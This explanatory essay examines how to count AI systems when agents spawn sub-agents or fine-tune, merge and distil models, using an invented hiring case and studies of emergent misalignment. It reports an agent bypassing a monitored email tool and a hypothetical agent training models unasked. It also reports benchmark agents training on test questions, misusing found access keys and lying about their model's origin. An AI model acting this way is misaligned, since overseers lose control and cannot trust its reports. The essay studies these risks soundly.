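# What counts as a distinct AI system when AI agents create, modify and combine other systems

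## Models, agents and the ways one AI system can produce another

The individuation of AI systems is the problem of saying where one AI system ends and another begins. Laws, public registers and courts depend on an answer because they attach duties to "an AI system" or "a model", which assumes that such things can be counted. A rule's *unit of governance* is the thing to which it attaches a duty, risk class, registry entry or liability. This unit is easy to identify for most products, such as cars, which each have a chassis number. Software was always harder to divide into units, and AI agents have made this worse because they can now start other agents, alter existing models and train new ones. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a proposal for public statistics from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, AI systems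 are "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves".

### Models, systems and agents

An *AI model* is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. A language model, for example, takes in text and predicts the next piece of text. The function contains a great many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and training changes them until the outputs are good. After training, the weights determine how the model behaves. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Some developers publish the file, and a model released this way is called *open-weight*. The computing used in training is usually measured in *FLOP* (floating-point operations), the number of arithmetic steps performed. The largest training runs use more than 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

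An *instance* is a running copy of a model with its own conversation or task history. Two people who type questions to the same chatbot at the same moment are talking to two instances of one model, and neither instance has access to the other's conversation. Instances are distinguished by their history rather than their hardware, because a single conversation can move between many chips in different parts of the world (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*).

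An *AI system* is one or more models together with the software, tools, instructions and interface that make them usable. For example, ChatGPT, the chat assistant from the US company OpenAI, combines a language model with a window to type in, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words (the *system prompt*), a store of past conversations, tools for searching the web and running code, and filters for forbidden content. OpenAI has replaced the model many times since it launched ChatGPT in 2022, while the product kept its name and its users. Other companies also rent access to the same GPT models for use in their own products. Because one system can use a succession of models and thousands of systems can use the same model at once, counting models gives a different total from counting systems.

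An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually through tools. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) lists the usual parts: a language model that decides what to do next, a history of what it has done, tools such as database queries, web requests and email, a longer-term memory and, in many cases, built-in checks on the agent's own behaviour. Its example is a customer-service agent that retrieves a support ticket, looks up the customer's account, drafts a reply, checks the draft against a policy and sends it. Older office automation ran through similar steps, but in an order that a programmer had fixed. An agent's model picks each step in light of the last one, so the same agent may take different paths on the same task. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

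Anthropic's engineers also divide an agent into the session (the log of everything that happened), the harness (the loop that calls the model and passes on its requests to use tools) and the sandbox (the closed-off computing environment where the agent's code runs), so that they can replace any one part without disturbing the others. The model can be replaced too. The *Claude Managed Agents overview*, which introduces Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, lists several models that work with the same harness. An agent therefore has no obvious core that determines whether it is still the same agent after its parts are replaced.

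### Agents that start agents

A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. The agent that divides the task, starts the sub-agents and gathers their results is the *orchestrator*. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes how they work in Anthropic's hosted service. A developer can create sub-agents beforehand, each with its own model, instructions and tools, and list them for the orchestrator to use. In one of Anthropic's sample configurations, the lead engineer runs on Claude Opus 5.5, and the two agents that review code and write tests run on Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. An orchestrator's list can also include the orchestrator itself, so that copies of it do the work. The orchestrator can also define an "inline" sub-agent during the task, which uses the orchestrator's model and tools and whose definition the service does not save. Each sub-agent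 keeps its own conversation history, but all of them share one set of files and one set of stored credentials.

These teams can be large. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude can write a short program that starts sub-agents and combines their results. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* puts the scale at "dozens to hundreds of agents per run", with 16 working at once by default and a maximum of 1,000 in total. By default, Claude aims for fewer than ten agents unless the task or the user calls for more. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* features the programmer Jarred Sumner, who had Claude translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language into another. The translation came to roughly 750,000 lines and took eleven days, with hundreds of agents working in parallel and two reviewers on each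 file.

杨 (2026), in *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* for the Chinese news site DoNews, reported a test that shows the appeal of agent teams. Anthropic hid 70 bugs in 116,000 lines of code. A single agent found between 14 and 27 per run, while a team of agents consistently found 66. Anthropic was demonstrating its own product, but competitors are selling the same idea. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a command in its programming tool Antigravity that sets a group of named agents to work on a task, with a shared message board and a verifier that checks the results. The feature has also reached people who do not program. OpenAI began to let some ChatGPT subscribers send one request to several agents at once on 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users*.

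How many agents a job involves is partly up to the developer. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) explains when developers should use fewer sub-agents and return the work to the main agent. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), from the software company Cursor, compares different mixes of models in groups of agents that built the database program SQLite from scratch. If a rule applied to each agent separately, a developer could raise or lower the number of regulated agents without changing what the software does.

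### Six routes from one system to another

Copying is a simple way to produce another AI system. Anyone who has the weights can duplicate the file, and the duplicate behaves like the original until someone alters it. Starting another instance is even simpler because it uses the same weights with a new history.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on new data, such as a company's past support tickets. It adjusts the model's existing weights and usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing that produced them. *Distillation* trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. The imitator is usually smaller, and it can learn much of the other model's behaviour without containing any of its weights. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models into one, usually with no further training. The simplest method is to average the corresponding weights, which works best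 when the models share a common ancestor. A model produced in any of these ways is a *derived model*, and each model it came from is a *parent model*.

An agent can also produce something new without changing any weights. When it starts a sub-agent, it creates a new history, with its own instructions and perhaps its own tools, that runs on an existing model. Some sub-agents end when they report back, and others stay available for further questions.

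The last route is to write new tools or software around a model. Kaptein and colleagues note that agents able to run code can write new functions, change their own prompts and create tools that persist. They imagine an agent that writes a small helper to send email directly, bypassing the email tool that its owner monitors. In March 2026 they judged this an emerging risk, because most agents in businesses could not run code without constraints. Claude Code already has a milder form of this. A user can save the program that Claude wrote to direct a team of sub-agents, and anybody who copies the project can then run it as a command, even long after the original conversation has ended.

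### An invented case: the hiring tool

Real incidents rarely combine all these routes, so an invented case is more useful for comparing rules. Suppose a company in the EU receives more job applications than its staff can read, so it asks an AI agent it has licensed to speed up the screening. The request does not mention a new model.

The agent runs on P, a model that a US laboratory trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. As orchestrator, it starts 20 sub-agents, 12 on P and 8 on Q, an open-weight model trained with 6×10^24 FLOP. It then fine-tunes Q on the company's data with 3×10^20 FLOP to make Q1. On a public website it finds Q2, a version of Q that a stranger has fine-tuned and published, and it merges Q1 with Q2 to make Q3. Finally, it collects many of P's answers and trains a small model, S, to imitate them, using 2×10^21 FLOP. Q3 ranks the applicants and S summarises their CVs. The agent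 reports that the job is done. The sub-agents shut down, but Q3 and S keep running.

| Model | Where it comes from | Training compute | Part in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | US laboratory | more than 10^26 FLOP | runs the orchestrator and 12 sub-agents; supplies the answers for training S |
| Q | open-weight model | 6×10^24 FLOP | runs 8 sub-agents; parent of Q1 |
| Q1 | the agent's fine-tune of Q | 3×10^20 FLOP on top of Q | goes into the merge |
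| Q2 | a stranger's published fine-tune of Q | unknown | goes into the merge |
| Q3 | merge of Q1 and Q2 | no further training | ranks applicants; still running |
| S | distillation of P | 2×10^21 FLOP | summarises CVs; still running |

Each of these steps is ordinary. An agent that can run commands can start a training program as easily as any other program, and the training takes little compute. Fine-tuning Q took one twenty-thousandth of the FLOP used to train Q itself, and training S took less than one fifty-thousandth of the FLOP used to train P. The tasks that Q1, Q3 and S perform suggest that they are new systems, even though so little compute went into making them. Q3, for example, ranks job applicants, which neither P nor Q was built to do. Training compute alone could suggest the opposite, and EU and US rules on the most powerful models both use it as a dividing line.

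### How many, which are new, and who answers

The case raises three questions: how many systems there are, which of them are new, and who answers for each.

Several counts are defensible. The company would probably count one system, its screening tool. An engineer might count two, because Q3 and S are separate programs that could each run without the other. Counting models gives six, three of which did not exist before the task. Counting agents gives 21 during the work and none afterwards.

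Whether Q3 and S count as one system or two affects their risk classification. The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties for permitted uses on "high-risk" systems. Kaptein and colleagues describe these as systems that make or support consequential decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services, and the Act's own list includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Q3 is plainly high-risk, but S only shortens CVs. If they are parts of one system, the strict duties cover S too, but if they are two systems, someone can argue that S only does preparatory work and deserves lighter treatment.

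Whether a system is new matters for registration, because the Act requires providers to enter most high-risk systems in an EU database. A *provider* develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional setting. The company surely thinks of itself as a deployer, because it bought an agent and used it. But if Q3 is a new system, the company has had it developed and has put it into service, which looks much like being a provider. In that case, an inspector would expect to find Q3 in the database, though nobody at the company knew it had to be registered.

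Suppose that Q3 marks down applicants who took a career break, and one of them sues. The fault might have been in Q from the start, or have come from the company's data, the stranger's Q2 or the merge. The US laboratory, the publisher of Q, the stranger, the seller of the agent and the company can each point to one of the others. Arbel and colleagues hold that a court has to settle "Which AI Did It?" before it can hold anyone accountable, which partly means tying each action of an AI to some human principal. In their example, set in 2030, a householder lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on a GPT model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors are involved: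 perhaps one Claude, perhaps 18, with the small agents as separate actors or as appendages. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the build of Claude that approved the connection. The company's 20 sub-agents would also be gone by the time a rejected applicant complained, though Q3 and S could still be examined.

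## Five tests of whether two AIs are the same

We can say which AI did something only if we can tell when two AIs are the same one. Two AIs can have the same weights, origin, manner, aims or owner, and they can share any one of these without the rest. People rarely face this question about each other, because a human's body, mind and motivation go together. Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, observes that nobody who reads about Reinhold Messner reaching the summit of Everest asks whether his body, his mind or his motivation to climb got there.

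Kulveit finds plants a better comparison. Pando is a grove in Utah of around 47,000 genetically identical quaking aspens that share one root system. A forester would count 47,000 trees, because felling one leaves the others standing, while a geneticist might count one organism. Both counts are useful because each person knows what the count is for. Kulveit's candidates for an individual AI include a single conversation, a model, a family of models that a company keeps updating under one name, a character, and even all of today's leading AIs together, since they learn from much the same data. At least five tests of whether two AIs are the same are similarly useful for a particular purpose in law or safety work.

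### Same weights

Two AIs pass this test if their weights are identical. Every instance of a model passes, and so does an exact copy of its file. Anyone who holds both files can compare them in minutes. An investigator can use the test to predict where a known defect will turn up again. If one copy of a model reveals passwords when a user phrases a request in a certain way, every other copy given the same instructions probably will too.

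The weights test misleads when one model runs under different instructions. Kulveit contrasts a system prompt that introduces a conversation between a wise fairy-tale squirrel and a young hero with one that introduces a helpful assistant. Similarly, a regulator who counted by weights would treat a children's tutor and a debt collector that run on one model as a single AI, but inspecting the tutor would reveal little about how the debt collector treats people. The test can also be too strict. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory, and the rounded model fails the test even though most users could not tell it from the original.

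### Same ancestry

Two AIs pass this test if both descend from one trained model through any chain of copying, fine-tuning, merging or distillation. A narrower version counts only inherited weights, which excludes distillation. Ancestry matters most for flaws that can pass from a model to its descendants. If someone finds a hidden flaw in a popular open-weight model, the owners of every fine-tuned version learn what to look for. Ancestry also matters when a company uses one AI to check another's work. If both descend from the same model, the checker may miss the same errors as the AI it checks. If that model had picked up an unwanted aim, the two might also cooperate more easily to pursue it.

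Knowing a model's parent reveals little about how much the model has changed since. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model expressed anti-human views or gave violent or deceptive advice on half of the test questions, while versions fine-tuned on secure code did so on none. The insecure and secure versions have the same parent, but they aren't interchangeable.

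Merging also means that models don't always fall into separate families. If someone merges two models with unrelated ancestors, the result shares ancestry with both, although those two share none with each other. A publisher may also misstate where a model came from, and investigators then have to rely on statistical tests of common origin.

### Same behaviour within a stated tolerance

This test requires three choices: a set of inputs, a way to measure the difference between two answers, and the largest average difference that still counts as "the same". In symbols, A and B are the same if

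(1/n) × Σ d(A(xᵢ), B(xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, d is the difference between two answers and ε is the tolerance. With yes-or-no answers, the left side is simply the share of cases in which A and B disagree. On 1,000 past job applications, a tolerance of 5% allows 50 disagreements. A language model can answer the same question differently on successive runs, so a careful tester compares how often each model gives each answer.

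The test can be run without access to the weights, and it suits questions of substitution, such as whether a company may swap one model for another without repeating its safety checks. It is misleading when two models from unrelated laboratories happen to give the same answers. Repairing one does not fix the other, and an applicant who sued the wrong laboratory would lose.

*This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) examines how people recognise an AI by its manner. A human parodist or a rival model can write text that readers take for Claude's, and Claude can write unrecognisably when instructed to. Loi separates surface habits, such as a fondness for the phrase "load-bearing", from a deeper pattern in what a response treats as important. He compares this to the difference between a guitarist who drops a few of David Gilmour's familiar phrases into a solo and one who can sound like Gilmour throughout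 a new composition. A behavioural test on too few or too familiar inputs would confuse the two. Loi therefore proposes blind ratings on unfamiliar tasks, with the brand name and catchphrases removed, but has not yet run the experiment.

Two models can also each be the same as a third within a tolerance without being the same as each other. Q3 is a merge of Q1 and Q2, so it might disagree with each of them on 4% of applications while they disagree with each other on 7%. At a tolerance of 5%, Q3 would count as the same as both Q1 and Q2, but Q1 and Q2 would count as different. A rule that uses this test therefore needs a fixed reference model to compare the others with.

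### Same goals, or acting as one agent

Two running AIs count as one agent if a single, fairly simple set of aims and beliefs predicts what they do about as well as a separate set for each would. This test adapts a criterion from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise it, the criterion is to look for the entities whose behaviour one can predict by ascribing coherent beliefs and desires to them, without dividing them too finely.

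An outsider who cannot observe the AIs' aims directly can look at what links them. They may have read the same text, share a memory store, or have been rewarded jointly in training. One link can exist without the others. For example, two copies of a model may solve separate halves of a maths problem for a joint reward without ever reading each other's work. Two models from rival companies that take turns in one conversation have both read all of it.

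The test suits rules about conduct. For example, if a company limits how much each agent may spend, an agent could get around the limit by starting sub-agents, unless the limit applies to the whole team.

The goals test can mislead in a debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. One model can play both sides, but the goals test would count them as two agents because the debaters want opposite verdicts. Kulveit doubts that such contests are always real, and invites readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make the right hand fence against the left. The fight is easy to stage, but it isn't a proper one because each hand's moves are too predictable to the other. Two AIs with the same training might be in a similar position even if they never communicate. If one predicts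 that the other will hold back a certain argument, the prediction is also evidence about what it will do itself, because they are so alike. Kulveit offers this as an intuition and reports no experiment.

One commenter on Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* called it a rehash of *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by Janus that describes language models as able to play a wide range of characters. A reply flatly denied this. The two overlap where Kulveit discusses one model with several characters, but his argument about coordination between separate AIs goes further than *Simulators*.

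A comment that Claude wrote from a reader's notes supports that argument with the example of split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres still largely cooperate after losing the main connection between them, perhaps because they developed together. A model that learns to hand subtasks to copies of itself might also learn to cooperate with them, and might keep doing so after a developer sets the copies against each other.

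Another reader found a gap in Kulveit's list. Some software passes work between sub-agents that run on different models and leave notes for one another. The reader thought this looked more like an organisation than like any of Kulveit's individuals. The hiring tool's 20 sub-agents are also more like an organisation than like the grove.

### Same responsible person

Two AIs pass this test if the same person or company is responsible for both. This is the natural test for liability, because a fine or a claim for damages has to reach someone who can pay it. It also stops a company from escaping a duty by dividing one system into twenty. Arbel and colleagues call the tie to a human principal "thin" identity, and use "thick" identity for what identifies the AI itself.

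However, one owner can run agents that work against each other. For example, an online marketplace might have one agent that bargains for buyers and another that bargains for sellers. The test counts them as one AI, and a buyer who suspects that the seller's agent lied would still not know which of the two to have inspected. The answer also changes when the marketplace sells one of the agents, even though the software stays the same.

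### Which AI a user is talking to

Philosophers have mostly asked which entity, if any, answers when a person types to a chatbot. David Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who had talked to a language model for a long time and often believed that a new being with its own name had emerged. He responds in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, which Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Chalmers ascribes only "quasi-beliefs" to such a being. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour fits the belief, so even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some.

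Chalmers argues that the entity a user talks to cannot be the model, which is an abstract function that stays the same during a conversation and behaves very differently with different users. It cannot be a piece of hardware, because conversations move between chips and each chip serves many conversations at once. He also rejects the *virtual instance*, meaning one model as it runs one conversation on whatever hardware is free, because a service can switch models halfway through a conversation without seeming to end the user's conversation partner.

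Chalmers settles on the *thread*, a series of instances that each receive the conversation history of the one before. The abstract for his *Selfridge Lecture* at Lehigh University calls these conversation partners "virtual entities". *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* relays his argument that a virtual entity can be perfectly real. An Amazon shopping cart also exists across many servers, yet reliably holds what the customer puts in it.

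Congdon objects that a thread need not involve any particular model. A developer could alternate GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet word by word, and Congdon expects, without having tried it, that the text would still make sense. A single instruction to play a villain would also reverse the quasi-beliefs while the thread continued. The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further, arguing that no lasting conversation partner exists because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next.

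Beckmann and Butlin base their reply to Birch on how these models process text. For each word or word fragment, a model stores numbers that encode its interpretation of the text so far, and it uses them to produce later words. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, the prediction that follows 100 earlier fragments draws on 64,000 links to this stored content. Some of the content resembles a plan. When Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", researchers detected a representation of "rabbit" before Claude began the next line, which did end in "rabbit". If another model took over after that line's first two words, "His hunger", it would have those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model probably brings in a new mind, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

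Their reply to Birch is weaker than their case against the thread. When a conversation moves between servers, the new server usually recomputes the stored numbers from the transcript, and because it runs the same model, the results are almost identical. The transcript and the weights, the two connections that Birch allows, are therefore enough to restore the plan.

Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views that count minds by character. Suppose a helpful assistant drifts during a long conversation into a different character that claims to be conscious. On one view, a second mind has replaced the first. The natural objection is that most people still regard Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain, as one man. The other view treats every appearance of that character on the same model as one mind, even across conversations that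 share no memories. In effect, two AIs must pass both the weights test and the behaviour test to count as the same. This view works only if a model's characters have clear boundaries, and the evidence for that is preliminary.

The thread definition is hard to apply to some sub-agents. A sub-agent that receives only a short instruction does not inherit the orchestrator's history, so it starts a new thread. But if the orchestrator passes its whole conversation to two sub-agents, both are its successors, and the definition provides no basis for calling either one the true continuation.

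Other philosophers doubt that one boundary works for every purpose. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, propose four levels at which to count, by analogy with software. Loi cites work by Douglas and colleagues that describes six coherent boundaries for an AI self: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and the system around the model. The six leave out ownership, which is reasonable for a theory of what an AI is, but a court would need to consider it.

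### The hiring tool under the five tests

Under the weights test, there are six systems. P, the orchestrator and the 12 sub-agents on P count as one system, Q and the eight sub-agents on Q count as another, and each of the other four models is its own system. Under the ancestry test, there are two families, one from P and one from Q. If only inherited weights count as ancestry, S has no ancestor among the others and forms a third family.

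Counting systems by behaviour requires test results. Suppose the company gives all six models the same instructions and the same 1,000 past applications, and asks whom to invite. P and S disagree on 30 applications, Q1 and Q3 on 40, and every other pair on more than 50. The models form four groups if we treat those that disagree on up to 5% of applications as the same, and six if the limit is 1%. Sub-agents with the same instructions would answer like the models they run on.

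The orchestrator and its 20 sub-agents work on one task under one plan, so by the fourth test they are a single agent during the job. Afterwards there is no agent, because Q3 and S run only when the company's software calls them. By the last test, there are four responsible persons if whoever made or ran something is responsible for it, or five if the seller of the agent is responsible for the sub-agents.

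| Test | Count | What falls together | What the count is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | 6 | P and 12 sub-agents; Q and 8 sub-agents; Q1; Q2; Q3; S | finding exact copies |
| Same ancestry | 2 | P, S and 12 sub-agents; Q, Q1, Q2, Q3 and 8 sub-agents | tracing inherited flaws |
| Same behaviour (5% tolerance, assumed results) | 4 | P and S; Q1 and Q3; Q; Q2 | deciding whether one model can replace another |
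| Acting as one agent | 1 during the job, 0 afterwards | the orchestrator and all 20 sub-agents | setting limits on conduct |
| Same responsible person | 4 | P (US laboratory); Q (its publisher); Q2 (the stranger); Q1, Q3, S and the sub-agents (the company) | deciding who pays |

The counts differ because each test leaves out whatever does not matter for its purpose. The behaviour and responsibility tests both give a count of four, but they group the systems very differently. S belongs with P by behaviour, but with Q1 and Q3 by responsibility.

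The choice of test affects which systems a recall would cover if researchers discovered a security flaw in Q. A recall of everything with Q's weights would cover Q and the eight sub-agents, which have already shut down. A recall of everything Q's publisher is responsible for would cover Q alone. Only a recall by ancestry would cover Q3, which is still ranking applicants.

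## How far a fine-tuned model differs from its parent

Q1 is the first new model in the hiring case, and the five tests give different results on whether it is still Q. A rule-maker choosing between them needs to know how much fine-tuning usually changes a model. Experiments have found widely varying effects. An hour of training can change how a model behaves on subjects that the training data never mentioned, but a test score can stay almost the same after ten hours.

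### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning starts with a copy of the parent's weights and a set of examples. In the hiring case, each example might pair a past application with the recruiter's decision. The training program feeds an application to the model and checks the probability the model gives to the recorded decision. If the recruiter wrote "invite" and the model gave that word a 20% probability, the program calculates for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that probability. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that raises it and continues with the next batch of examples.

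Each training step changes the model's numbers very slightly. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) went through their examples four times with a step multiplier that fell from 0.00001 to 0.000002. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Either method leaves the parent's file unchanged and produces a second file of the same size and layout with slightly different numbers.

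### Low-rank adaptation

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. A model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices, and processes text by multiplying by one matrix after another. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Training adjusts only B and A, which are both thin. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B might be 4,096 by 8 and A might be 8 by 4,096. Their product has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. The shared dimension, here 8, is the *rank*. Each row of A picks out one feature of the input, and the matching column of B determines what to add to the output when that feature is present. A rank-8 correction can therefore respond to only eight features at each matrix.

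For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers to train, according to the formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). That is about 0.4% of the 16,777,216 numbers in the full matrix. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports results as good as or better than full fine-tuning, with up to 10,000 times fewer numbers to train.

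The fine-tune changes practically every weight in W, although 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W contains, are enough to describe all the changes. The product of B and A has an entry for each of the 16.8 million positions in W, and hardly any of those entries are zero. A developer who reports a 0.4% change and an inspector who reports a 100% change could both be right, because the developer is counting the numbers that describe the changes and the inspector is counting the weights that changed.

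### One model or two

B and A fit in a small file called an *adapter*. *DAgent* (2025) explains that a developer can merge an adapter into the parent's weights or keep it as a plug-in. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes loading adapters on top of the base model for testing, then merging them into it before a second round of fine-tuning. Switching off a plug-in restores the parent exactly. One copy of the parent can also serve many customers, each with a different adapter.

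It is better to count the parent with each adapter as a derived model, and the adapter alone as a component. There is a case for counting the parent and its adapter as one model, since the adapter does nothing alone and is stored as an accessory to the large model file. But the parent's weights W and the adapted weights W + BA define different functions. Merging the two also produces an ordinary stand-alone model that behaves like the parent with its adapter on, apart from rounding, and few people would deny that this is a second model. If the count depended on whether anyone had merged the files, a developer could reduce two models to one by changing a file format.

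If the hiring agent made Q1 as an adapter, an inspector would find that the large file on the company's server matched the published Q exactly, even though Q1 was judging applicants. The inspector would also need the adapter and a record of whether it was on when the system judged a given application. Software can also apply an adapter at partial strength, so one small file can produce a continuous range of models, but only the settings actually used are worth counting.

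### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known case of a small fine-tune with a large effect is a GPT-4o model that turned hostile after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Betley and colleagues, who ran the experiment in 2025, used the term *emergent misalignment* for the way training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Others have since reproduced the effect. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the same code to obtain a misaligned model, which was then used to study how traits pass between models through seemingly unrelated data.

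*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of safeguards, in which a model merely refuses fewer harmful requests. Its review of earlier work finds emergent misalignment across model families, sizes and training methods, even with a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter changes a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix using 8,192 numbers, 0.05% as many as the matrix contains. The kind of misconduct depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful things directly.

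Misaligning a model by fine-tuning takes very little computing. Each of the misaligning runs in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* took 20 to 75 minutes on one GPU, the kind of chip used for AI training. An H100, a common GPU, performs at most about 10^15 arithmetic steps (FLOP) a second at the usual precision, so a 75-minute run is less than 5×10^18 FLOP. That is under a sixtieth of what the hiring agent used on Q1.

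Some of the change seems to build on what the parent already contained. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared the internal activity behind aligned and misaligned answers in several fine-tuned models, then ranked the models' attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another, by their link to misalignment. Three of the top five locations were the same in every model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the parent's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned the answer would be afterwards. Studying the parent can therefore give an investigator some idea of where a fine-tuned model might misbehave.

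The size of the effect is harder to predict. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training produced misalignment, but that the result was very sensitive to minor features of the data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, but this was largely an artefact of response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the content, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A description of the training data, such as "6,000 coding examples", is therefore a poor guide to how a fine-tuned model will behave, and someone has to test the model.

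### Ordinary fine-tuning and safeguards

Most companies fine-tune on harmless material, but this can still weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys studies that found this effect even with standard datasets for teaching models to follow instructions. Among the explanations it gives are that safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or may rely on a small share of the weights. A third is "elasticity", which means that further training tends to pull a model back towards its state before safety training, because it learned from far more text in its original training.

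*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning on four harmless datasets weakened the safeguards of three models that process speech and sound. On two safety tests, the safeguards' failure rate rose from single digits to as much as 87%. The highest figure comes from harmless recordings that the researchers had specially selected, so a company's everyday data would probably do less damage.

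The company in the hiring case would probably not notice such a loss. Ranking CVs doesn't involve dangerous requests, so checking the quality of the rankings would not show whether Q1 had kept Q's safeguards. The publisher's safety report on Q is also weak evidence about Q1, because fine-tuning may have removed those safeguards.

### What survives

Zhang and colleagues describe even emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. Elasticity also implies that something of a model's earlier state persists, since a model can only be pulled back towards a state that has had a lasting effect on its weights.

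Fine-tuning often brings out skills that the parent already has. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on improving four small language models that had only their original training. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, the untouched models averaged 12.8%. With a few examples in the prompt and no chat format, the same models scored 31.5% without further training. The fine-tunes made by the agent that ranked first overall averaged 24.7%, so much of their apparent new skill was already in the parents.

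The exception was function calling, in which a model must write a correctly formatted request to a software tool. Examples in the prompt barely helped (1.5% to 1.7%), but the same agent's fine-tuned models reached 75.9%. On competition mathematics, its fine-tuned models scored 5.0%, no better than the original models with examples in the prompt.

Unwanted traits can survive further training too. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example. After harmful fine-tuning, a model that describes images described a skydiving scene that was not in the picture, and an AI judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After more fine-tuning on harmless data, the score fell to 55, but the description was judgmental and stereotyped. This is only one picture, but it shows why a company that fine-tunes someone else's model cannot assume that its own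 data will remove unwanted traits.

The evidence that fine-tuning preserves skills is less complete than the evidence that it weakens safeguards. PostTrainBench tests each fine-tuned model only on the skill the agent was trying to improve, so it does not show whether other skills got worse. Even the target skill can get worse. For example, models fine-tuned by an agent running on Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 14.8% on school arithmetic problems, compared with 20.4% for the original models.

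### How well agents fine-tune models

The hiring agent fine-tuned Q without being asked to, and research suggests that current agents could do this. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small model, a target test, internet access and one H100 for ten hours, with no starter code or training data. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began with about 203,000 training examples, and its first attempt ran out of time after nearly six hours. It cut the data, tracked down a missing configuration file and trained again. The model's HumanEval score rose from 0% to 37.3% in 9 hours and 20 minutes. The agent's usage cost $4.62, and ten hours of the GPU would cost about $30 at most.

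Rank and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the best agent averaged 23.2% across the seven tests, while the versions fine-tuned by the models' makers averaged 51.1%. Agents did better when they had one clear target. For example, one agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own fine-tuned version.

Some agents broke the rules by training on the test questions, using access keys they had found to generate data without permission, or downloading and submitting a model that someone else had already fine-tuned. Agents that did the last of these gave a false account of where their model came from. The company in the hiring case has only the agent's word that Q1 descends from Q, unless someone compares the weights.

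Agents did more in later tests. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 attempts, averaging nearly four training runs each. The agents reliably completed the whole process and improved on the parent in all seven tests. By November, Gao and colleagues measured 36.4% on PostTrainBench for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Part of that rise is due to test conditions, because GPT-5.4 scored 20.2% in March and 26.2% in Gao and colleagues' set-up, which gave agents extra guidance.

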